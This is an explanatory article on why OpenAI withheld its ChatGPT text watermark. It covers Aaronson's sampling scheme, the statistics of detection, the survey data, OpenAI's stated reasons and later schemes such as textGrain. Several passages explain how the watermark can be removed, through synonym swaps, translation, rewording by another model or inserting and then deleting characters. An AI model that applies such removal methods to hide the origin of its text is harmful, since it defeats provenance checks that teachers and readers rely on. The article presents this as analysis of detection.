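# Why OpenAI withheld its ChatGPT text watermark

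## How OpenAI's text watermark worked

In 2022 OpenAI built a hidden watermark for the text its models write and a tool to detect it, but released neither. When the Wall Street Journal disclosed the tool in August 2024, it had been ready for about a year and OpenAI's staff had debated it for about two, according to the summary in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. OpenAI defended withholding them that month. In October 2026 it announced a different text watermark, textGrain, for users in the European Union.

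Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, came up with the earlier watermark. He took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Whether the company was right to withhold the watermark depends a good deal on what the watermark could detect, and most of that can be worked out with fairly simple mathematics.

### How a language model picks its words

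A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. OpenAI's GPT models had about 100,000 possible tokens, according to Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. At each step, the neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token. Software on OpenAI's server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the random draw, asking the same question twice usually produces different answers.

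Some tokens are more predictable than others. Aaronson told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that after "The ball rolls down the", GPT assigns a probability of more than 99% to "hill". In other places, several words may be about equally likely. Entropy measures this unpredictability. It is near zero when only one continuation is likely and rises as the probabilities spread out.

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in these choices that a program called a detector can recognise using a secret key. The detector can report a watermark in text that has none (a false positive) or miss one that is there (a false negative). A classifier, by contrast, guesses from a text's style whether AI wrote it, and needs no watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions one stylistic clue, that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect.

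Aaronson also considered a much simpler method, in which OpenAI would log everything its models write and check suspicious text against the log. He told Filan that the problem is privacy. People edit what they copy, so the lookup would have to match snippets, and a clever person could then use it to learn what other customers had been generating. A match also wouldn't always show that the text came from OpenAI's models, since a list of the first hundred prime numbers looks the same whoever wrote it.

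### Aaronson's scheme

The scheme doesn't change the model's probabilities, only the source of the randomness used to pick tokens. For each new token, the server gets that randomness from a pseudorandom function, which is a calculation that uses a key. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation exactly, but its outputs look random to everyone else.

1. It takes a candidate token i together with the few tokens just before it, and feeds this string and the secret key into the pseudorandom function. In the version Aaronson described to Filan the string was five tokens long, candidate included.
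2. The function returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. Every candidate gets its own.
3. The server picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the probability that the model gave to token i.

Suppose the model is describing the weather and gives "grey" a probability of 0.6, "overcast" 0.3 and "damp" 0.1, and the function returns 0.50, 0.80 and 0.85 for them. Raised to the powers 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, these numbers become about 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. "Overcast" has the highest result, so it is the next word. "Damp" started with the highest number, but because its probability is 0.1, that number is raised to the tenth power and needs to be very close to 1 for "damp" to be chosen.

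Aaronson worked backwards to this rule from the requirement that token i still come up with probability exactly p_i. Goldwasser gives a short proof in the lecture notes *Watermarking Large Language Models*. Picking the largest r_i^(1/p_i) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i. If r_i is uniformly random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time on an alarm clock that goes off at an average rate of p_i. Among several such clocks, each rings first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. Here the rates are probabilities that add up to 1, so token i's share is p_i.

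To a reader without the key, then, "grey" still appears six times in ten. This makes the watermark distortion-free, meaning that, averaged over keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it. Goldwasser describes another early design, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, that lacks this property. It sorts the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list and makes the green words more likely. A larger boost to the green words makes the watermark easier to detect but the text worse. Aaronson recalled in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the point people found most counterintuitive was that a watermark could avoid this trade-off.

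Aaronson's detector needs the text and the key, but not the model's probabilities, which nobody can recompute from an essay handed in without its prompt. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over all the tokens. A token with an r of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the score, and one with an r of 0.99 adds 4.6. People who write without the key choose their words without regard to r, so their tokens add 1 each on average. The watermarked model chooses tokens with a high r more often, so its text gets a higher score.

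### How much text the detector needed

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta that builds on Aaronson's scheme, gives the exact distribution of scores for unmarked text. It is a gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal the number of tokens. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, should therefore score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14.

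If the text carries the watermark and every token was an even choice between two words, the rule always picks the word with the larger r. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, and its contribution to the score averages 1.5. The passage scores about 300, seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

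Now suppose that only 40 of the 200 tokens offered an even choice and the other 160 were certain. Those 160 tokens would appear whatever their r values, so they add an average of 1 each, as they would in human writing. The 40 real choices add about 60 between them, for a total of about 220. Roughly one unmarked passage in twelve scores that high. To keep false positives to one in a thousand, OpenAI would have had to set the threshold at about 247, and the detector would have missed more than 95% of marked passages like this.

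More text of the same kind does help, though it takes a lot of it:

| Passage | Expected score, unmarked | Expected score, marked | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, all of them even two-way choices | 200 ± 14 | 300 | 7.1 |
| 200 tokens, 40 of them even two-way choices | 200 ± 14 | 220 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 tokens, 1,000 of them even two-way choices | 5,000 ± 71 | 5,500 | 7.1 |

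Aaronson described to Filan a theorem about how much text the detector needs. The number of tokens grows as the logarithm of 1/α divided by the square of the average entropy, or choice, per token, where α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. With a fifth of the entropy per token, the detector needs twenty-five times as much text. Reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

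A better test can improve on this somewhat. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) keeps Aaronson's way of choosing tokens but scores them differently. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the text, the new test is close to the best possible for any detector that works without access to the model. But every test needs some entropy. If the model has only one possible token at each step, a distortion-free watermark can't change the text, so there is nothing to detect. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang, 2026) explains that this is no great loss, because where a person and a model would write the same words, a detector that flagged the model's text would also flag the person's.

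The method therefore works well on an essay of a few pages but badly on a short factual answer. It also works badly on proofreading because the model chooses only the few words it corrects, as Anthropic notes about its own watermark. It is less clear how well the method works on code. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than other text because so much of it has to be exact, but Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, thinks that variable names, spacing and the many ways to solve the same small problem usually leave plenty of room for one.

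The score is a sum over the short strings fed into the pseudorandom function, so changing one word spoils only the five strings that contain it. Light editing therefore leaves most of the signal in place, though this doesn't apply when another program rewords the whole text. Longer strings would make the watermark more fragile, while shorter ones would make it easier to notice because the same word combinations would keep being favored. Aaronson advised guessing how many words an editor would leave between changes, then making the string as long as possible while keeping it shorter than that.

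Even with five tokens, repetition is a weakness. The same string always gets the same r, so under a fixed key the same prompt always produces the same answer, as Sander and colleagues note. Aaronson's remedy was to mix in some true randomness, which made the watermark fainter. Repetition also limits his guarantee that no user could tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. Christ, Gunn and Zamir observed in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) that this guarantee appeared to hold only if no two outputs shared a sufficiently long string, and a determined user can prompt a model into repeating itself.

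Their own scheme closes this gap. It begins each answer with ordinary random sampling and tracks how much randomness has gone into the text. Once there is enough, it uses the text so far as the seed for the pseudorandom function and watermarks what follows. That seed is very unlikely to repeat, so Christ and colleagues could prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the marked model from the original, even by sending many prompts and adapting each to the earlier answers. Aaronson considers this a substantial improvement on his scheme.

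### From a lecture to a working tool

Aaronson presented the watermark publicly in his November 2022 lecture in Austin, shortly before ChatGPT came out. By then, Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had built a working prototype. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for "a reasonable signal". This roughly matches the arithmetic above for prose in which the model often has several plausible next words. He hoped OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases.

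In the spring of 2023, Aaronson told Filan that the prototype seemed to work very well but was not yet running on the servers that customers used, and that OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons. He was planning a paper and kept giving talks, including one that August at a Simons Institute workshop in Berkeley, which he mentions in *Palate cleanser* (2023). He never published the paper. He says that by the time he sat down to write it, researchers in the field had already absorbed the scheme and moved past it.

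OpenAI did release a classifier on 31 January 2023, after weeks of alarm in schools about ChatGPT and homework. Kirchner and Aaronson were both among its authors. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, warned that it "will be wrong sometimes", as Fortune (2023) reported. In tests on a "challenge set" of English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as likely AI-written, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

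If ChatGPT wrote twenty of a hundred essays handed in to a teacher, a classifier with those rates would catch about five of them. It would also flag about seven of the eighty honest essays, so most of the students under suspicion would be innocent. A watermark detector has a large advantage over a classifier because its operator can set the false positive rate in advance by choosing the threshold. That calculation treats the r's as independent random numbers, which, as Lattimore acknowledges, is not strictly true of real text. Aaronson also argued to Filan that as language models improve, any given classifier should become less accurate at distinguishing their text from human writing, because the models are meant to predict what a person would write.

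OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy, and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from and how it was made. By the Wall Street Journal's timeline, the watermark was ready for release at about the same time.

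## The case for withholding the watermark and the case for releasing it

For about a year after the watermark was ready, the argument over releasing it stayed inside OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal then viewed internal documents and spoke to people who knew the project, one of whom said, "It’s just a matter of pressing a button" (quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, 2024).

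The Journal reported that OpenAI's staff wavered between the company's stated commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users. Some opponents of release had worried that a watermark would make ChatGPT's writing worse, but OpenAI found no such effect, according to BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024). Some employees still thought the watermark was effective. Others suggested trying unproven methods that might be less controversial with users, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*.

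Staff also had to decide who would get the detector. If too many people had it, BGR explains, bad actors could work out the watermarking technique and make it largely useless. But restricting it too tightly would leave few teachers able to check an essay. One proposal was to offer it to educators or to companies that help schools identify AI-written work.

The internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written "enough new text". That condition matters because a detector that almost never misses a long essay can miss most short answers. The Journal reported the figure without a text length or a false positive rate. BGR ignored the condition and took the figure to mean that the detector catches 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous, warned that "enough" could mean many books' worth. That is too pessimistic for ordinary prose, because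 Aaronson had reported a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. Fisher also pointed out that students hand in short, lightly edited papers. This objection is harder to answer, because the 99.9% figure doesn't show how well the detector would work on such papers.

### The two surveys

OpenAI ran two surveys in April 2023, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's summary of them. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users thought a tool for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations of using AI, and nearly 30% said they'd use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn’t".

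The first survey may be the one OpenAI (2024) mentions in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on AI-generated media. OpenAI wrote that in 2023 it had commissioned a poll of 18,000 people in nine countries about disclosing and detecting AI-generated content, but it did not give the results.

The two surveys are compatible. The first polled the general public about an idea and, as far as the Journal's summary shows, mentioned no drawbacks, while the second polled customers about a product they used. Customers' fear of false accusations was reasonable in April 2023, when OpenAI was offering its own error-prone classifier. But the question was about detection technology in general, and users had no way of knowing how often a watermark detector would be wrong.

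The last question was about a rival that did not watermark, but much of the press coverage left out that condition. The Verge wrote in its subheading that some users would use ChatGPT less if it included watermarks, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* also gave the 30% figure without the condition. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that nearly a third of loyal users would be "turned off". BGR began by saying that about a third would stop using ChatGPT altogether, though it described the question correctly later in the article.

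The 30% figure applies only if ChatGPT has a watermark and a rival doesn't. It doesn't measure how many people would cut back if every chatbot had one, and that number could be much smaller. The figure is also based on what people said they would do, and "less" could mean anything from skipping one question a month to cancelling a subscription.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI responded to the Journal on 4 August 2024 by updating its May blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said it was still considering the text watermark while it researched alternatives, so the headline that it had "scrapped" its plans was exaggerated. The update gave two risks of watermarking, a reason for working on other media first, and an alternative that OpenAI thought might be better.

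One risk was that users could remove the watermark. OpenAI called it highly accurate and said it held up against "localized" tampering, such as paraphrasing. OpenAI said it was less robust against "globalized" tampering, such as translating the text, rewording it with another generative model, or inserting a special character between words and then deleting it. These methods leave few of the original short strings of tokens intact. OpenAI concluded that it was trivial for bad actors to get around the watermark.

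This can't have been the whole reason, though, because OpenAI had already accepted the same weakness in images. In the Partnership on AI case study, OpenAI noted that even an unsophisticated person could strip the metadata from an image by taking a screenshot. It still began adding metadata to every image generated by DALL·E 3 in early 2024. In May, it argued that the metadata was useful for building trust because people could not easily fake it, even though they could remove it.

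The other risk was stigma. OpenAI said its research suggested the watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, such as non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing tool. The update included no figures from that research. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that some employees had raised the same concern internally.

A watermark could put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage even when the detector is right. Suppose that two researchers do the same work, and one drafts the paper in fluent English while the other writes notes in Korean and asks ChatGPT to turn them into English. Only the second paper carries a watermark, so an editor who takes the watermark as a sign of laziness or fraud will treat the two unequally. This problem is separate from the familiar worry that classifiers mistake the plain English of non-native speakers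 for a machine's. A watermark detector doesn't rely on style, so it shouldn't make that mistake.

The two risks are worse together because a determined cheat would remove the watermark, while someone who used ChatGPT openly would leave it in. Honest users would therefore be overrepresented among the people the detector flagged. I think this is the best argument OpenAI had, although it never combined the two points this way.

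OpenAI also acknowledged in the update that the watermark's false positive rate was low, but pointed out that even a low rate produces many errors when applied to a large volume of text. If the rate were one in a thousand, a teacher checking human-written essays in batches of eighty would wrongly flag about one essay every twelve or thirteen batches. A website screening ten million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag ten thousand.

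OpenAI could have lowered that number by raising the threshold. With a false positive rate of one in a million, the website would flag ten posts a day, and the detector would need only about twice as much text to work as well as before. Essays are usually long enough for that, but posts of a sentence or two aren't. The objection is therefore strong against screening the whole internet but much weaker against checking coursework. The number of false positives also depends on how much human writing people check, since text that ChatGPT wrote can't produce one.

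As an alternative, OpenAI proposed attaching cryptographically signed metadata to a text to record where it came from. Anyone could verify the signature but only OpenAI could produce it, so OpenAI said there would be no false positives. It added that the research was at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge how well the method would work.

Signed metadata helps a writer who wants to prove where a text came from. It does little about a student who copies an essay out of ChatGPT, because ordinary copying and pasting leaves the metadata behind. The watermark is in the words, so it is copied with them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) later made a similar point about images, explaining that metadata can get lost in uploads, format changes and screenshots, and that a watermark can survive some of these.

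Finally, OpenAI said it had put audio and visual content first because people widely considered it riskier, given what its models could do at the time. This was consistent with the voluntary commitment on provenance that OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023, which, as OpenAI quotes it in the case study, covered only audio and visual content. That priority would explain a delay in building a text watermark, but by August 2024 the watermark had been ready for a year. To release it, OpenAI would still have had to run a detector, decide who could use it and deal with disputed results.

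### The fear of losing users

Competition was another reason, according to the Journal's reporting and Aaronson. Aaronson wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had decided against the watermark mostly because of the risk to the product. He said they feared that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competing model without a watermark.

Aaronson worked at OpenAI during much of the debate, so he was well placed to know. But he had designed the watermark and wanted it released, and he was writing years later. He referred readers to the Journal for more, so his account and the Journal's may not be fully independent. Still, the two accounts are consistent, and OpenAI probably would not have asked users about a rival without a watermark unless someone there was worried about one.

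OpenAI did not give this reason in its August 2024 update or in the Partnership on AI case study, and its spokesperson did not give it to the Journal, at least in the remarks that SiliconANGLE quotes. The spokesperson called the method "technically promising" and said that OpenAI's caution was necessary given the complexities and the likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". The case study comes closest when it mentions a goal of matching or exceeding other companies' commitments on image provenance. But OpenAI was worried there about seeming less responsible than its rivals, which would be a reason to release a watermark.

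A commercial motive doesn't make the other reasons wrong, and it can even support a public-spirited argument, which Willison made on the day the story broke. Several companies already offered highly capable models, so a determined cheat could choose one without a watermark. OpenAI would lose the customer, and the teacher would still receive an unmarked essay. Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

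The strength of this argument depends on who would leave. More than 70% of the users surveyed did not say they would use ChatGPT less, and their text would have carried the watermark. But the people who left might have been the ones teachers wanted to catch. Simon, a commenter on Daily Nous, distinguished two groups who would avoid a watermark: students who cheat, and workers whose good reports would lose value if readers knew that AI had helped. Simon thought that society gains from stopping the students but loses from discouraging the workers. Another commenter replied that if readers would reject a report after learning how it was written, that is a reason to tell them.

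Commenters there also disagreed about what rivals would do. One, who signed as Ian and had taught for fifteen years, expected OpenAI to set a precedent as the market leader, because Google and Anthropic would look irresponsible if they didn't follow. Another expected rivals to hold out because that would give them an edge over OpenAI, and the 30% figure was a serious threat only if this second commenter was right.

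### The case for release

Supporters of release could point to the four-to-one majority for a detection tool and to teachers who wanted one. Aaronson says academic colleagues have been "begging" him for a way to tell whether their students are using AI to cheat. But the supporters' main argument was about the ordinary cheat, who is less determined than the ones in OpenAI's and Willison's examples.

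Ian's comment on Daily Nous is the fullest version of this argument from a teacher. In Ian's experience, students who put real effort into cheating are "vanishingly rare", and most cheaters don't cover their tracks at all. Ian wrote that since ChatGPT, students who would never have handed in someone else's paper were handing in a chatbot's, because it was easy and seemed legitimate. "Watermarking would be a speed limit," Ian wrote. Some drivers will always go 85 in a 55 zone and get away with it, but the limit still slows traffic.

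On this view, even a watermark that is easy to remove can work if it makes cheating enough of a nuisance that many students don't bother. OpenAI said the watermark could survive paraphrasing, so a student who changed a few phrases would still risk being caught. Fisher replied that outside developers would soon offer apps to remove it. If one of them were free and took a single click, the nuisance would nearly disappear. The speed-limit argument therefore depends on how easy removal becomes and how many students hear about it, and neither side had evidence on that in 2024.

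Withholding the watermark also didn't spare students from detection, because schools could use classifiers instead. Aaronson now refers his colleagues to one called Pangram as a first line of defense. A commenter on his blog complained that Pangram had flagged parts of a children's book that the commenter's wife had written. One anecdote can't establish an error rate, but the watermark would have competed with classifiers like this one. OpenAI compared the watermark's false positives with signed metadata, which has none, but a teacher in 2024 was more likely to be choosing between a watermark detector and a classifier.

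Detection might even have brought in some users. When OpenAI released its classifier, Fortune quoted Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district. Page expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. The survey question about an unmarked rival could not measure this effect, because only people who already used ChatGPT were asked, and only about whether they would use it less.

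The main reply to these arguments is that a watermark that catches only careless people may give false assurance about everyone else. Suppose again that ChatGPT wrote twenty of a hundred essays, and that half of the students who used it removed the watermark. The detector finds the other ten essays, but ChatGPT also wrote ten of the ninety that pass. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that an essay is AI-written from one in five to one in nine. That is useful, but a teacher who treats every clean result as proof of honesty will be wrong ten times. Nate Sharadin, another commenter on Daily Nous, added that a company's detector can only rule out that company's model, and the student may have used a different one.

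OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 partly out of concern that people were relying on it for consequential decisions despite its clearly stated limitations. In the case study, OpenAI concluded that users may ignore such warnings, and saw "significant risk" in any method that gave policymakers, the media or consumers a false sense of confidence. It wanted to wait until a method's benefits significantly outweighed that risk, but admitted that it didn't know how it would recognise that point, except that the method would have to be harder to evade. Because this test was so vague, OpenAI could have kept waiting indefinitely.

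A detector can at least avoid encouraging people to treat a missing watermark as proof that a human wrote the text. When OpenAI previewed a public tool for checking images in May 2026, it said the tool would draw no definite conclusion if it found no watermark or metadata. A text detector could have worked the same way, reporting the watermarks it found and never certifying an essay as human, although some teachers would still have read too much into a blank result.

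OpenAI could also have started with a limited release. Giving the detector to educators, as had been proposed, would have shown how teachers used it and how many students removed the watermark. OpenAI took this approach with images in May 2024, when it invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to test its image classifier. It did so for text only after European law required machine-readable marking. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", but OpenAI now gave uncertainty as a reason for a limited launch. In a passage that the developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes, it said that starting in the EU alone "gives us room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

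## What tests show about removal, false accusations and quality

When OpenAI defended its caution in August 2024, it called the watermark highly accurate but gave no detection rates. In October 2026, it published rates in a technical report on textGrain, the watermark it was about to switch on in the European Union. Weijie Su, the report's corresponding author, studied Aaronson's scheme from outside OpenAI for several years before joining the company in May 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026). Because textGrain is not the watermark OpenAI withheld, its results are only indirect evidence about the reasons OpenAI gave in 2024.

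### How textGrain differs from Aaronson's scheme

In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, whereas textGrain uses the key only to adjust the probabilities of words, then draws one at random.

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a China Science Daily article, quotes a simplified example from Xiang Li, the report's first author. Suppose the model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, so textGrain is distortion-free. Both words can still appear under any single key. A detector with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favored words than chance would produce.

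The full procedure has more steps. In the report's example, as 机器之心 describes it, six words could follow "The morning was".

1. The key and the preceding words sort the vocabulary into random blocks. Here "warm" (0.30) and "calm" (0.10) form one block, "cold" (0.25) and "sunny" (0.10) another, and "mild" (0.15) and "bright" (0.10) a third. The blocks have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.
2. textGrain works out several alternative sets of odds for the blocks. The key determines which blocks each set favors, but together the sets average out to the original probabilities.
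3. The key selects one set. In the example, the odds become 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
4. The server draws a block at random using these odds, then a word from that block in the original proportions. In the example it draws "cold".

The chance of "cold" has risen from 25% to about 49%, while the chance of "warm" has dropped from 30% to 3%. A different key could have raised the chance of "warm" and lowered the chance of "cold" instead.

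An entropy budget limits how much the watermark can change the odds. If H is the entropy of the model's original probabilities, the key may remove at most βH on average, where OpenAI sets β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 there is no watermark. A larger β makes the watermark easier to detect but the choice of words less random. The odds in the example keep about four fifths of the original entropy. Because the limit applies to the average over keys, a particular key can remove more than βH at a particular word.

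### Removing the watermark

OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector set to a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). OpenAI described the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", which is expected given the low entropy of mathematical writing.

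Editing lowered detection much more. In 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊.

The drop is so steep because a string survives only if all its tokens stay the same. With strings of five tokens, like those in Aaronson's scheme, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 59% of the strings intact, and replacing a quarter leaves only 24%. Changes do less damage when they are clustered together. A student who rewrites only the first quarter of an essay alters almost none of the strings in the rest.

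The 17% figure is also for a passage of only about 300 words. The gap between marked and unmarked scores, measured in standard deviations, should grow with the square root of the passage's length. By that rule, the detector would catch nearly 90% of 2,000-word essays with a quarter of their words replaced. That estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI's detection rate rose more slowly between 200 and 400 tokens than the rule predicts. But the rate for a full essay should still be well above 17%.

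In 2024 OpenAI said its watermark held up against localized tampering, such as paraphrasing. Swapping one word in four for a synonym, also a localized change, hid textGrain in most of the passages tested. This doesn't prove the 2024 claim wrong, because the watermarks and the tests differ. OpenAI made its claim without giving a text length, a false positive rate or any measure of how much paraphrasing the watermark could survive.

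Aaronson's earlier watermark may have been harder to remove than textGrain. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compare the two in theory. They consider a text of n tokens in which the share still watermarked after editing shrinks as n^(−p) and the uncertainty of each token shrinks as n^(−q). For long texts, Aaronson's watermark can be detected when 2p + q is less than 1, but textGrain can be detected only when p + q is less than 1/2.

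If q is 0.4, for example, each time the text becomes ten times longer, the surviving share can fall by almost half under Aaronson's scheme, but by only about a fifth under textGrain, before detection becomes impossible. The difference disappears when q is zero, which means that the words stay equally unpredictable however long the text is. These results describe what happens as texts grow indefinitely long, so they don't give a detection rate for any particular essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the weakness to textGrain's fixed number of alternative sets of odds. They also construct a scheme that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

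Two of OpenAI's competitors have run their own tests on unedited text. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's researchers detected textGrain in 89% of 200-token answers from an open-weight model, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is better than the 80% OpenAI achieved at a looser false positive rate, but the tests used different models and questions.

The rate dropped to 67% when Meta added speculative decoding. In this common way to speed up a language model, a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. OpenAI's method for combining watermarking with speculative decoding raised the rate to 84% but produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta's new watermark, TextSeal2, scored 91% without speculative decoding and 89% with it.

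On 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral reported in *Keyrings and TextOrca* that it had detected its own watermark in 91–95% of 256-token answers, also at a 0.1% false positive rate. Mistral ranked its watermark ahead of textGrain and TextSeal2 when all three reduced the variety of the model's output by about the same amount. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, because Mistral was testing its own watermark against rivals and chose the settings. Meta's earlier test, which used settings Meta chose, had found TextSeal2 and textGrain about level on ordinary generation.

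Better detection of unedited text doesn't make a watermark impossible to remove, and a theoretical result suggests nothing will. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues, proves that an attacker can remove any watermark without the key and without making the text much worse, if two assumptions hold. First, the attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt. Second, the attacker can make small changes that preserve quality often enough, and a series of such changes can lead to a wide range of other good answers.

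The result also covers "semantic" watermarks, which mark the ideas in a text instead of the individual words. Aaronson hopes these will be much harder to remove, but he accepts that no method is likely to be foolproof.

So OpenAI was right that a determined person could remove the watermark. The theorem doesn't establish how many people would do so, which is what OpenAI and the teachers who wanted a detector disagreed about. Li told 樊 that textGrain is currently useful mainly against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged. If the teacher on Daily Nous was right, most students who cheat do this.

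### False accusations

If schools checked a million essays without a watermark, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says even that rate is unlikely to be good enough for education.

A stricter threshold would falsely flag fewer honest students but miss more marked text. The first row of this table uses OpenAI's results for unedited psychology passages. The other rows are rough estimates from those results, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in marked and unmarked text.

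| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged per million unmarked texts | Marked 200-token passages detected | Marked 400-token passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 80% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 55% | about 80% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30% | about 60% |

The trade-off is severe for a paragraph or two, so a school could avoid much of the problem by refusing to test short answers.

When people edit ChatGPT's text to avoid detection, a larger share of the detector's accusations are false, even if its false positive rate stays the same. Suppose a school system checks a million human-written passages and 250,000 passages from ChatGPT with textGrain switched on, all 400 tokens long. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 10,000 of the human passages and, if nobody edits, 230,000 of ChatGPT's, so about 4% of the flagged passages are human-written. If everyone who used ChatGPT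 replaces a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 42,500 of the ChatGPT passages but still flags 10,000 human ones, and the human-written share rises to 19%.

A correct detection can also lead to an unfair accusation. 樊 reports that OpenAI warns its watermark can't show how much of a text a person wrote. A student might write an essay, ask ChatGPT to rewrite two weak paragraphs, and hand in a text with a detectable watermark. The teacher might then wrongly conclude that ChatGPT wrote the whole essay.

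### Two different harms to non-native speakers

This distinction matters for OpenAI's claim that watermarking could disproportionately affect non-native English speakers. There is good evidence that classifiers harm them by flagging writing that is entirely their own. For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven classifiers on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the classifiers wrongly labelled about 61% as AI-written. Many classifiers treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words.

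A watermark detector doesn't rely on writing style, so it should avoid that bias. OpenAI described a different harm, in which the detector correctly reveals a writer's use of AI to readers who may look down on it. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* summed up the concern as "Branding AI text may hurt non-English speakers", which could mean either harm.

Writers who leave ChatGPT's text unedited give the detector a strong signal, so raising the detection threshold would hardly protect them from exposure. A more accurate detector would expose more of them. A rule about how teachers, editors and employers may use the result would help, for example by allowing AI for translation and asking people to disclose it.

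OpenAI said in 2024 that its own research suggested this effect, but it doesn't appear to have published that research. To support the claim, OpenAI would need to show that non-native speakers use ChatGPT for writing more than others do, and that readers treat them worse when they know ChatGPT was used. Both are plausible, but without the data, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the effect would be or compare it with the harm classifiers were already doing to the same people.

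### Quality and variety

OpenAI did not cite worse writing as a reason for withholding the watermark in 2024, and its internal tests had found no drop in quality. The question of quality came up again in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text. John Gruber attacked the plan on Daring Fireball, his widely read blog about Apple, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026).

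Gruber wrote of watermarking that "by definition it must make text worse." He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and he wants a model to choose the best word every time. A watermark sometimes makes it choose another word for reasons unrelated to the reader.

Aaronson replied that Gruber had misunderstood how language models choose words. A model already picks at random among plausible words, so there is no perfect original for the watermark to spoil. The unmarked text was "only ever a cloud of probabilities" before the software picked the words. Aaronson also recommended *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good* (2026), a post in which the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that watermarking need not reduce quality. In Aaronson's summary, a model could have given a vast number of about equally good answers, which leaves plenty of room to choose one that carries a signal.

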